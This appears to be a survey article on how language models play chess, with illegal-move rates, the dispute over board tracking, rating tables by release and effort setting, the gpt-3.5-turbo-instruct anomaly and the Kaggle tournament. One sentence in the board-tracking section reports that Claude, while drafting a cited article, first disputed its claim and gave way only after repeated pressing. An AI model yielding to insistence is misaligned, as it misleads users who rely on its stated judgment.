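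*ChessBench* reports much worse results using a coherence score, which multiplies the legal-move rate by the share of clean games. In July 2026, the top five models were GPT-5.4 (0.915), GPT-5.5 (0.890), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.810), Claude Fable 5 (0.764) and o3 (0.716). *ChessBench* concludes from such figures that frontier models forfeit as much as a tenth to a third of their games.

The two sources agree fairly well, again with the exception of GPT-5.5. If a game lasts 40 moves and errors are independent, a coherence of 0.915 corresponds to a legal-move rate of 99.8%, 0.810 to 99.5% and 0.716 to 99.2%. The independent list gives GPT-5.4 99.7% at high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.5% at medium effort and o3 99.2%. For these three models, "fewer than one move in a hundred" and "up to a third of games" describe much the same behaviour, counted first per move and then per game.

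### The dispute over board tracking

Some critics argue that illegal moves prove that language models have no adequate internal model of the board. *ChessBench* states this claim strongly and attributes weak play to the failure. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, makes a broader claim about generative AI. He opens with a computer-generated video in which a chess player slides his opponent's pawn sideways, which is poor evidence about models that play chess through text. yosefk (2025), in *LLMs aren’t world models*, argues from a game in which he deliberately played weak moves that would seldom appear in training data. This is a better test because memorised openings help less.

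The main evidence in *ChessBench* is an experiment with Claude Opus, which chose a legal move 8% of the time when it had to work out the legal moves itself and 73% of the time when they were supplied. This shows that working out the legal moves was hard for the model, but *ChessBench* acknowledges that this may not be the same as losing track of the board. A missing board model also cannot explain why Claude Opus still failed more than a quarter of the time when it only had to copy one of the supplied moves. The 8% is puzzling too, since Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both made legal first attempts about 95% of the time on the independent list, even without reasoning.

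Illegal moves may not be the main cause of weak play, because the models that make the fewest do not always have the highest ratings. GPT-5.4 leads *ChessBench* on coherence but is rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) reports that Claude, which wrote the text, at first disputed the article's claim and accepted it only after he pressed the point repeatedly.

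The leading models now rarely make illegal moves, which is good evidence against the claim that language models cannot keep to the rules. On the independent list, GPT-5's first attempts were legal 91.2% of the time without reasoning and 100% of the time at medium effort, over 22 games. But the harness sends the current position with every request, so a model can do well without tracking anything from move to move. The high rates show that these models can find a legal move in a position they are given, which is less than many people mean by a model of the board.

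Some evidence suggests that models can rebuild a position from the moves. Willison describes experiments in which a model played better when asked to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one, possibly because this helped it reconstruct the board. Karvonen argued in 2024 for "emergent world models" in chess-playing language models, in a paper listed in a bibliography by the writer Gwern.

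*Chess-World-Model* (2026) proposes a more direct test, built from 10 million games. The model receives only a sequence of legal moves and must reproduce the exact position, including details that a board diagram doesn't show. A model can't pass by producing a familiar-looking move, and the test measures board tracking separately from move choice.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asks models to evaluate 500 impossible positions, such as a board with two white kings. It instructs them to leave the evaluation blank and describe the problem. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the broken rule but failed because it also gave a numerical evaluation.

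## Chess strength from one model release to the next

Now that the leading models seldom lose through illegal moves, their chess ratings depend mostly on how well they choose among legal ones. ChessBench LLM, an independent list, is the longest record of these ratings. The version dated 15 November 2026 covers models from November 2022 to November 2026. The project is small, and its maker limits the number of games to control costs. Most Grok models and the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Kimi have played even fewer games because of slow replies and faulty connections.

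The table shows each developer's reasoning models in order of release. The last column gives the change from the row above, with its standard error in brackets, calculated from the two deviations. A dash under "Effort" means the list gives no setting.

| Developer | Model | Released | Effort | Rating | Deviation | Games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | – | 148 | 58 | 83 | |
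| | o3 | April 2025 | – | 1334 | 130 | 27 | +1186 (142) |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | medium | 1085 | 203 | 22 | −249 (241) |
| | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | high | 1430 | 78 | 39 | +345 (217) |
| | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | high | 1072 | 97 | 62 | −358 (124) |
| | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | high | 1148 | 98 | 30 | +76 (138) |
| | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | high | 378 | 61 | 38 | −770 (115) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | high | 1587 | 87 | 23 | +1209 (106) |
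| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | high | 1996 | 51 | 61 | +409 (101) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | default | 345 | 62 | 48 | |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | high | 1963 | 76 | 51 | +1618 (98) |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | high | 2178 | 105 | 18 | +215 (130) |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | high | 2124 | 142 | 6 | −54 (177) |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | medium | 2243 | 105 | 13 | +119 (177) |
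| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | high | 1010 | 181 | 17 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | medium | 1174 | 318 | 5 | +164 (366) |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | high | 1783 | 190 | 4 | +609 (370) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | high | 1164 | 280 | 4 | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | high | 1867 | 117 | 11 | +703 (303) |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | – | 1269 | 66 | 52 | |
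| | Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | – | 1445 | 58 | 65 | +176 (88) |
| | Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | high | 1081 | 255 | 2 | −364 (262) |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | – | −48 | 303 | 5 | |
| | V3.2 | December 2025 | thinking | −55 | 193 | 8 | −7 (359) |
| | V4 Flash | April 2026 | max | 920 | 148 | 15 | +975 (243) |
| | V4 Flash, July version | July 2026 | max | 1417 | 128 | 11 | +497 (196) |

### OpenAI's reversals

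OpenAI's series is uneven by both parts of the test, because a few steps account for most of the gain and some of the falls exceed twice their standard error. The net gain from o1 to GPT-6 Astra is 1,848 points. The steps from o1 to o3 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol add up to a gain of 2,395 points, and the remaining steps add up to a loss of 547.

The drop from o3 to GPT-5 is about as large as its standard error, so it isn't a good reason to think GPT-5 is the weaker player. GPT-5.2's drop of 358 points is 2.9 standard errors and GPT-5.5's drop of 770 points is 6.7, so chance alone would rarely produce either one.

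The evidence that GPT-5.2 is weaker than GPT-5.1 is less secure than GPT-5.2's standard error suggests. Counting draws as half a win, GPT-5.2 scored 75% in 62 games, while GPT-5.1 scored 47% in 39. GPT-5.2 has the lower rating because it met weaker opponents. If each model's opponents were all of similar strength, Elo's formula puts GPT-5.2's opponents at about 880 and GPT-5.1's at about 1450. The two models were therefore measured on different parts of the scale, and any error in how the list connects those parts would directly affect the difference between their ratings.

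GPT-5.5's fall is much harder to explain away. All five of its entries, which range from no reasoning to the highest effort and cover 201 games in total, are rated between 103 and 523. At high effort it scored 41% against opponents that averaged about 440 by the same rough calculation, close to the random mover's 400. Each game at that setting cost at least $1.06, compared with at least $0.91 for GPT-5.4. These costs give no sign that GPT-5.5 had stopped reasoning at length, although the two models' prices per token may differ.

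Illegal moves could account for part of the fall. At high effort, 97.2% of GPT-5.5's first attempts were legal, down from 99.7% for GPT-5.4. If half of all retries also failed, GPT-5.5 would forfeit about 43% of 40-move games and GPT-5.4 about 6%. If retries nearly always succeeded, both models would rarely forfeit, and the cause would have to be weaker moves. Another chess list had GPT-5.5 almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, so something in this harness probably hurts the model's play. In that case, the fall is real under these conditions but a poor guide to GPT-5.5's general chess strength.

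The size of the last gain in the series depends on which model counts as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is rated 409 points higher, a difference of about four standard errors. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in the same month, has a rating of 1740 at high effort after nine games. That is 153 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but with a standard error of 162, the difference is too uncertain to establish an improvement.

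### Google's jump and plateau

Google's series has one very large gain, of 1,618 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. None of the later changes reaches twice its standard error. The series is uneven, as OpenAI's is, but unlike OpenAI's it has no clear reversal.

The date of the jump depends on the effort setting. At medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is only 278 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the much larger gain came with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. At high effort, the jump came with Gemini 3 Pro, and the gain from Gemini 3.1 Pro was modest.

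Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, scores 2025 at medium effort, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released eight months earlier. Strength at this setting did not measurably improve, but the cost per game reported by ChessBench LLM fell by more than 90%, from $1.13 to about $0.10. Developers set their own prices, so the computation used may not have fallen by the same proportion.

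Google's cheaper Flash models show a similar plateau at medium effort. Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) is rated 1866, 3.5 Flash (May 2026) 2018, 3.6 Flash (July) 1889 and 3.8 Flash (September) 1453. The last drop is uncertain because 3.8 Flash has played only 12 games at that setting and its rating deviation is 216, so the fall is 1.8 standard errors. At high effort, the same model is rated 2003 after five games.

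Some of the flatness near the top may come from the list itself. Its strongest anchor, the engine Eubos, has a fixed rating of 2357 and a record of 63 wins, one draw and no losses. By Elo's formula, that score implies opponents about 840 points weaker on average. If Eubos mostly met the leading models, which are only 100 to 400 points below it on the list, then its fixed rating is too low relative to theirs. Each loss to it would then lower a model's rating somewhat too much, and progress beyond this level would be hard to see in the list.

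ChessBench LLM converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to about 2130 on the scale that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses for human players, and GPT-6 Astra's 1996 to about 1760. The conversion is a rough approximation, according to ChessBench LLM, and relies on a survey of players who have both kinds of rating. Stockfish had passed 3700 on a rating list for engines by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*.

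### Anthropic, xAI and the open-weight models

Claude models were late to improve at chess. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) each lost all six games they played with reasoning on, and both are rated just under 160. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1010 in November 2025, the same month Gemini 3 Pro reached 1963. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025.

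Chess ratings have risen across releases, but the list has too little data to show whether the rise was steady. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, both at high effort, the gain is 773 points with a standard error of 262. The only model listed between them, Opus 4.6, played five games at a different effort setting. Opus 5.5 has one win and three losses, so the 95% interval for its rating is wide, from 1410 to 2156. Fable 5.2 is rated 703 points above Fable 5.1, a difference of 2.3 standard errors, but Fable 5.1 had played only four games and lost them all. Four losses to strong opponents don't show how much weaker a model is than those opponents. Neither Claude series can yet be classified under the test for steady and uneven progress.

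The xAI record contains little informative data. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast have more than 50 games each, and their ratings differ by 176 points, exactly two standard errors. Grok 4.3 is then rated 364 points lower based on two losses at high effort, a difference well within its error.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranked far down the list in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a rating of −171 over 392 games, enough to make its rating one of the most precisely measured. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, lost all five of its games. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best result that year among open-weight models with a fair number of games, with a rating of 681 over 52 games at high effort.

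DeepSeek's V4 Flash changed this in 2026. At maximum effort it scored 920 in April, and a revised version scored 1417 in July. At high effort the revised version scored 1584, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol from the same month, at 1587. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that mark eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from September, scored 1270, but it had played only three games, too few to show a decline. The gains from V3.2 to the first V4 Flash and from there to the July version are both more than twice their standard errors, so DeepSeek's improvement is well supported even though the ratings are rough.

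### Models that answer without reasoning first

OpenAI has also released a line of models that reply directly, and the list includes many more games for most of them than for the reasoning models. These models are easier to compare from one release to the next because they all do little or no reasoning.

| Model | Released | Rating | Deviation | Games | Legal first attempts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
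| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 45 | 299 | 47.8% | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 45 | 204 | 86.9% | +506 (64) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | −209 | 45 | 199 | 81.5% | −215 (64) |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | 45 | 211 | 83.5% | +156 (64) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 122 | 45 | 204 | 89.8% | +175 (64) |
| GPT-5, no thinking | August 2025 | 220 | 61 | 54 | 91.2% | +98 (76) |
| GPT-5.1, no thinking | November 2025 | 487 | 58 | 59 | 96.1% | +267 (84) |
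| GPT-5.2, no thinking | December 2025 | 645 | 57 | 68 | 97.5% | +158 (81) |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | March 2026 | 172 | 144 | 8 | 93.2% | −473 (155) |
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | April 2026 | 103 | 98 | 20 | 93.1% | −69 (174) |

This series improves steadily from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the only long run of steady gains on the list. The five gains average 171 points, and none differs from that average by much more than its error. GPT-4 Turbo was weaker than GPT-4, and GPT-5.4 was weaker than GPT-5.2, both by more than the error, though GPT-5.4 had played only eight games. Although GPT-5.2 is a high point in this series, it was weaker than its predecessor in the reasoning series.

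The ten models rank in almost the same order by rating as by legal-move rate, so much of the steady rise in ratings probably comes from a decline in forfeits. The random mover's record supports this. It has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on the list, and a player that picks moves at random seldom gives checkmate, so most of those wins must have come from opponents that broke the rules. A rating below 400 mainly measures how often a model breaks the rules.

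GPT-3.5 Turbo's true rating may be lower than the table shows. It is one of three models rated exactly −500, which suggests a floor, although chessbenchllm describes its system as having none. If there is a floor, GPT-4 gained at least 506 points over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model released in September 2023, does not fit the pattern. It has a rating of 1643 over 118 games, with 56 wins, 23 losses and 39 draws, and costs less than four cents a game. The next best model that does not reason before moving is the chat version of GPT-5.2, rated 658. By Elo's formula, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct should score more than 99% of the points against it.

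No model on the list passed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, until Gemini 3 Pro 26 months later. OpenAI's reasoning models took three years. GPT-5.6 Sol falls just short at 1587, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the first in the main series to pass it. No open-weight model has passed it yet.

### Explaining gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI describes this model as having "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models" (quoted by Willison), so general ability is unlikely to explain its chess strength. Three other explanations have dominated the discussion. The model may have been trained on more or better chess games. It may do well because testers can give it an unfinished game record to continue. Or competing models may have had the same skill and lost it when their developers trained them to chat.

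In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran the most thorough of the early experiments, with 878 games on a budget of $100. He gave the completion models the opening lines of a file in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess games. The lines described a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, with their ratings and titles, and ended at "1.", where the first move belongs. The model then continued the file by supplying the moves. This did not work with the chat models, which added explanations or wrote text that his program could not read as moves. He instead told them to play as a top grandmaster and sent each move of the game as a message.

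The models played against Stockfish, weakened to levels estimated at about 1300 to 2000 Elo. Each model's estimated rating was the average rating of its opponents, plus or minus an amount from a FIDE table that depends on the percentage scored. An illegal move lost the game.

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
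| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | None; it lost every game |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | None; it lost every game |

The 16% figure overstates how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made mistakes about the rules. In 53 of the 70 games counted, the model wrote "1-0" or "1-", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move, nearly always while playing Black. Acher analyzed 48 of these positions with Stockfish, which found a forced checkmate in 19 and an advantage of more than five pawns in another 25. The model was in effect resigning lost games, as players do in real game records. GPT-4's illegal moves, by contrast, were ordinary mistakes about where the pieces could go.

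Acher also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached a rating of 1742 at temperature zero, where it picks the most likely token, and 1519 at 0.8. His overall estimate of 1750, give or take 50, therefore refers to temperature zero. The model's rating was about 44 points lower when it played Black than when it played White.

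Changing the names and ratings at the top of the game record had almost no effect (1752 against 1742), and Acher concluded that there was no magic prompt. This was a weak test of whether the model imitates the players named in the record, because the altered version still described players of grandmaster strength, rated 2737 and 2612. It remains unknown whether the model would play worse if the record named two beginners.

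Memorised games may explain the model's first dozen moves, but they cannot explain its results in unfamiliar positions. The strongest objection to the model at the time was that it merely repeated games it had memorised, so Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, which lead to positions that hardly ever occur in real play. The model finished 71 of them without an illegal move. Acher did not estimate a rating from these games because the random moves usually left one side far ahead. Carlini also found that the model played well in positions that had never appeared online, and he thought its style resembled a person's.

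The failure of text-davinci-003 helps most in choosing between the explanations. Acher gave this older completion model the same kind of game record to continue, and its games lasted 12 moves on average before it attempted an illegal move. Continuing a game record is therefore not enough to produce good chess, and the newer model must have learned something the older one had not.

Training data is the obvious candidate explanation. Willison cites a December 2023 OpenAI research paper, which states that GPT-4's training text included chess games in PGN, filtered to those by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has not disclosed what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. If it was trained on a similar collection, a strength of around 1750 is roughly what one would expect from a program that predicts such players' moves and sometimes makes mistakes.

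*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports on a Llama model trained on chess data that reached an estimated rating of 2630, some 900 points above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It won or drew more than half of its games against a Stockfish level rated about 2500. The paper also retests an earlier chess-trained model by Karvonen, which was rated about 2000 as White but 1301 over both colours. Its training games always had a strong engine playing White, so a language model's chess strength depends closely on whose moves it learned to predict. However, an older GPT-2 model trained for chess failed to finish a single game against the weakest Stockfish level.

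But data cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-4 was trained on the games of strong players and still reached a rating of only about 1300 in Acher's test. Acher took this as the first solid evidence that training a model to chat makes it worse at a well-defined task. The comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo, which broke the rules in 28 of 30 games, supports the same conclusion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of chat training, because the chat models also received the game in a different form, and Acher lists differences in training data as an alternative explanation. GPT-4 also had some help, since Acher automatically corrected its incomplete pawn promotions and did not do so for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

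Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes how, a year later, the blogger Dynomight extended the comparison to other developers' models. Dynomight gave the same prompt to models ranging from a small Llama to GPT-3.5 and had them play Stockfish at a low setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive. Dynomight suggested that large models might learn chess and then lose it through instruction training, that this model might have seen more chess games, that its architecture might differ, or that chess might have to compete with other material in the training text.

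Rauno notes in *Rauno's Shortform* that in other developers' model families, Dynomight found no comparable gap between the chat models and the base models, which have had no training in conversation. This is evidence against the first suggestion, because the base models should have played much better if chat training generally destroyed chess skill. More likely, those base models had little skill to lose, which again points to OpenAI's choice of training text. The test may have underrated them, though, because a base model continues text, and a request addressed to a grandmaster is a less natural beginning for a chess game than a half-finished game record.

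Dynomight's follow-up experiments came closest to settling the matter. According to Willison, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when Dynomight gave it three examples of a position with a valid reply and had it write out all the earlier moves before adding its own. GPT-4o is a chat model, so chat training had evidently not erased its chess skill, but the usual conversational request failed to bring it out. Dynomight came to favour the same explanation, that presenting a game as a conversation sharply reduces the quality of the moves.

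The three explanations are therefore mostly complementary. Strong games in the training text supply the skill, prompting with a game record draws on it directly, and chat training makes it harder to elicit. Together, they explain why chat models from developers who may never have included such games play poorly, and why GPT-4 played worse than an older type of OpenAI model.

The PGN explanation fits the independent list less well. The standard prompt there shows the position as well as the moves so far, and the model must answer in the notation of chess engines, which PGN files do not use. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received the same prompt as every other model, it played at a rating of 1643 without the format that supposedly explains its strength. Chat models receive the same list of moves and make poor use of it, so they lack something other than the game record. Willison noted in November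 2024 that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess. A year later Gemini 3 Pro led the list by reasoning at length before each move.

### Kaggle's tournament and leaderboard

The chess contest on Kaggle Game Arena provides a partial check on the independent list, because its organisers ran their own games with their own harness. The eight models in the exhibition of 5–7 August 2025 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The organisers seeded them using preliminary test games (*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*). Each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*).

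OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final. Luke McShane's *LLM chess* (2025), a column in *The Spectator*, prints one of their games, in which o3 played White. On move 11, o3 pushed a pawn and let Grok's bishop attack its queen, with a rook behind it on the same diagonal. Instead of moving the queen, o3 put a bishop in the corner next to the rook and lost the queen for a bishop. Four moves later, Grok recaptured a pawn with its queen, on a square where o3's knight could check the king and attack the queen at once. With the queens gone, o3 was winning, and Grok resigned on move 54.

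McShane calls the quality of play "woeful" but also a huge step forward from two years earlier. Both judgements are fair. Most games at the exhibition ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, which ChatGPT could not have managed in 2022. Nearly all of the games opened with the Sicilian Defence, a reply by Black with an extensive literature, and the models made their serious errors after leaving familiar lines.

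Such short matches are a poor way to rank players. If the better model wins 60% of games, equivalent to a lead of 70 Elo points, and there are no draws, the weaker one would still win a four-game match 18% of the time and tie another 35%. In the all-play-all ranking behind the exhibition, o3 has an estimated human rating of 1686 and second-placed Grok 4 has 1395, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). That 291-point gap means o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4, so the stronger model did win this knockout.

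Such ratings vary in level from list to list, so the order of the models is more informative. On the independent list, o3 is also well ahead of the other exhibition models listed, with a rating of 1334. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on has 546, o4-mini at high effort 408, Gemini 2.5 Pro 345, Claude Opus 4 without reasoning 292, DeepSeek R1 −48 and Kimi K2 −138. Grok 4 is missing, but its close relative Grok 4 Fast has 1269, which would rank second, as Grok 4 does on Kaggle.

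In the standings that Kelly announced on 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, with a "significant performance increase over the Gemini 2.5 generation". The platform's chess coverage that week ended with a match between them. Among models released by that date, the independent list also ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, at 1963, and Gemini 3 Flash second, at 1866. The old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is third at 1643, and the next reasoning model is Grok 4.1 Fast at 1445. The difference between the two Gemini models is smaller than its standard error, so the lists' agreement on their order could be chance, but both models are clearly ahead of every other reasoning model.

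Kaggle's result, obtained with different prompts and opponents, also supports the largest single step on the independent list, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. It agrees only with Gemini 3 Pro's high-effort rating, since the model's medium-effort rating of 623 would have placed it behind GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, both Grok Fast models and o3. The February standings predate Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot be used to check OpenAI's sharp drop in April 2026 or its recovery.

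## What more thinking and larger models add

A new release usually differs from the last in several ways at once, so testers can isolate one cause of improvement only by keeping the others constant. They can do this best by running one model at several effort settings, which changes only how long it reasons. They can also compare several sizes of one open-weight family, though the developer may have trained the sizes somewhat differently. To measure what training on a game adds, they can compare a model with its version from before that training.

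### Effort in LLM Chess

Kolasani and colleagues ran o1, o3, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini at different effort settings against the random mover. They report gains of up to 15 percentage points from low to medium and up to 20 from low to high. Their fuller set of games, which also covers o3-mini, contains some larger gains.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 37.5% (56 games) | 67.0% (44) | – |
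| Grok 3 Mini | 58.7% (52) | – | 86.4% (44) |
| o4-mini | 70.9% (74) | 84.3% (159) | 96.1% (38) |
| o1 | 78.7% (47) | 91.2% (40) | – |
| o3 | 96.3% (41) | 100% (48) | – |

o3 gained little because it had almost no room to improve. For o4-mini, the number of tokens per move roughly tripled at each step, and the score rose by 13 and then 12 points. By Elo's formula, those two gains are worth about 137 and 265 rating points, since a player already close to 100% has to become much stronger to score any higher. The second figure has a standard error of about 150, so it doesn't show that returns were growing, but there is no sign of them shrinking against this opponent.

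The extra thinking improved o4-mini's play. The model lost no games through invalid replies at any effort setting. The share of its games that ended in checkmate, almost all of them wins, rose from 45% at low effort to 69% at medium and 92% at high, while the share that reached the move limit fell from 28% to 7% and then to zero. Part of o3-mini's gain came from giving fewer invalid replies. It lost 29% of its games that way at low effort and 2% at medium.

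Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a similar comparison, because users can switch its thinking on or off. With thinking on, its score rose from 40.5% to 62.2%, its wins rose from 2 of 42 games to 9 of 37, and its losses through invalid replies fell from 12% to none.

Both small OpenAI models also scored higher at medium effort than at low against the weakest level of the Komodo Dragon engine. o3-mini rose from 10.6% to 39.5%, about the same gain as against the random mover, and o4-mini rose from 30.3% to 53.8%, a larger gain than it made against the random mover. At high effort, with timeouts counted as losses, o3-mini rose further to 63.6%, while o4-mini fell slightly to 50.0%. The standard error of each change from medium to high effort is about 11 points, so o4-mini's result is compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss.

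Kolasani and colleagues also compared the engine-based ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.69 (p = 0.09). Six of their eight rated players are o3-mini and o4-mini at three settings each, so much of this correlation may exist because longer thinking helps with both tasks.

### Effort on the independent chess list

The independent list has more recent models and a much wider range of opponents. The table gives ratings from the November 2026 copy, with the deviation in brackets, and the average cost of a game. The costs for GPT-5.5 with thinking on and for the GPT-5.6 models are lower bounds. Sol, Terra and Luna are GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026.

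| Model | | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rating | – | – | 623 (73) | 1963 (76) | – |
| | Cost | – | – | $0.26 | $2.19 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rating | 328 (78) | 649 (67) | 1866 (104) | 1755 (127) | – |
| | Cost | $0.02 | $0.13 | $1.27 | $2.46 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Rating | 103 (98) | 523 (55) | 464 (59) | 378 (61) | 501 (72) |
| | Cost | $0.06 | $0.50 | $0.79 | $1.06 | $4.20 |
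| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rating | – | 1225 (97) | 1507 (100) | 1587 (87) | 1495 (103) |
| | Cost | – | $0.50 | $0.99 | $1.20 | $1.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Rating | – | 472 (103) | 567 (126) | 506 (112) | 1250 (108) |
| | Cost | – | $0.16 | $0.40 | $0.49 | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rating | – | 457 (120) | 307 (113) | 735 (125) | 1585 (114) |
| | Cost | – | $0.09 | $0.14 | $0.44 | $0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Rating | – | 188 (62) | 516 (62) | 681 (72) | – |
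| | Cost | – | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.09 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro gains 1,340 points from medium to high effort, nearly 13 times the standard error, but high effort costs about eight times as much per game. GPT-5.6 Sol gains 282 points from low to medium effort, barely two standard errors. With further increases in effort, it gains 80 points and then loses 92. Both changes are well within their standard errors of about 130 points, so the list gives no reason to pay for more than medium effort with this model.

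GPT-5.5 plays better with thinking than without, by more than two standard errors at each of the four thinking settings. Among those settings, its rating does not rise consistently with effort. The largest gap, 145 points between low and high, is 1.8 standard errors, so the order could easily be due to chance. A game costs at least $4.20 at extra high effort, compared with at least $0.50 at low, with no measurable improvement in play.

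Unlike Sol, Terra and Luna play weakly up to high effort, then gain 744 and 850 points respectively at extra high, each gain about five times its standard error. Testing Luna only at low, medium and high effort would have missed most of its strength. At extra high effort, Luna has almost the same rating as Sol at high effort, and it costs at least $0.92 a game, against at least $1.20 for Sol. More thinking can make up for the difference between these models in chess.

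Several of these models make one very large gain, with small or unclear changes between other effort settings. Gemini 3 Flash makes its large gain between low and medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro between medium and high, and Terra and Luna between high and extra high. gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, is the clearest case of gradual improvement, with gains of 328 and 165 points.

The size of the large gains is less certain than the standard errors suggest. The two lowest-rated anchors are the random mover at 400 and a Maia engine at 1628. Ratings between them depend entirely on games among language models and other players whose ratings are also estimates. By Elo's formula, Gemini 3 Pro's opponents averaged roughly 450 at medium effort and 1840 at high effort, so its two ratings come from opposite sides of this gap. Its rating clearly rose with more effort, but the reported gain of 1,340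 points may be too large or too small by several hundred.

Gemini 3 Pro's rating at medium effort may also reflect forfeits more than the quality of its play. At that setting, 95.2% of its first attempts at a move were legal, compared with 99.7% at high effort. It lost 9 of 34 games to opponents mostly about as strong as the random mover, and such opponents rarely deliver checkmate. If all nine losses were forfeits, the rating would be 623 however good its other moves were. This is conjecture because the list doesn't give the causes of losses.

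The strongest recent models gain less from additional effort. Raising effort from medium to high adds 141 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 132 for GPT-6 Astra and 99 for Gemini 4 Argon. Each gain is less than twice its error. Argon's cost rises from about $0.10 to at least $0.80 a game. These models may already do most of the useful thinking at medium effort, though the shortage of strong anchors would also make differences near the top appear smaller.

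Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, ran GPT-5 on eight general evaluations at all four of its effort levels. High effort used 23 times as many tokens as minimal effort and cost 23 times as much. At minimal effort, GPT-5 performed near the level of GPT-4.1. The two are also close in chess, with ratings of 201 and 122. At medium effort, GPT-5's chess rating rises to 1085, but its games cost about 330 times as much as at minimal effort. Chess therefore seems to prompt far more thinking than ordinary exam questions do.

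### Why the returns flatten or reverse

The best-documented reason is that a model runs out of time or tokens before it answers. When o4-mini at high effort played the second-weakest Dragon level, 8 of its 30 games ended because no reply came within ten minutes. Kolasani and colleagues then allowed 20 minutes, and 7 of 29 games still timed out. Because the extra time made little difference, they suspect that certain positions trigger a failure in the model. They also think OpenAI's servers may have been at fault.

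Token limits cause the same problem in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of 100 computer-generated positions that each have one best move. In October 2026, the auditing organisation Generality Labs found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. The test counted these as wrong answers, so longer thinking could lower a score even if the model's chess was no worse. In the second version of the test, the harness prompts a model to continue when it reaches the model's output limit. If the whole budget runs out, the harness requests an immediate move at the lowest effort setting.

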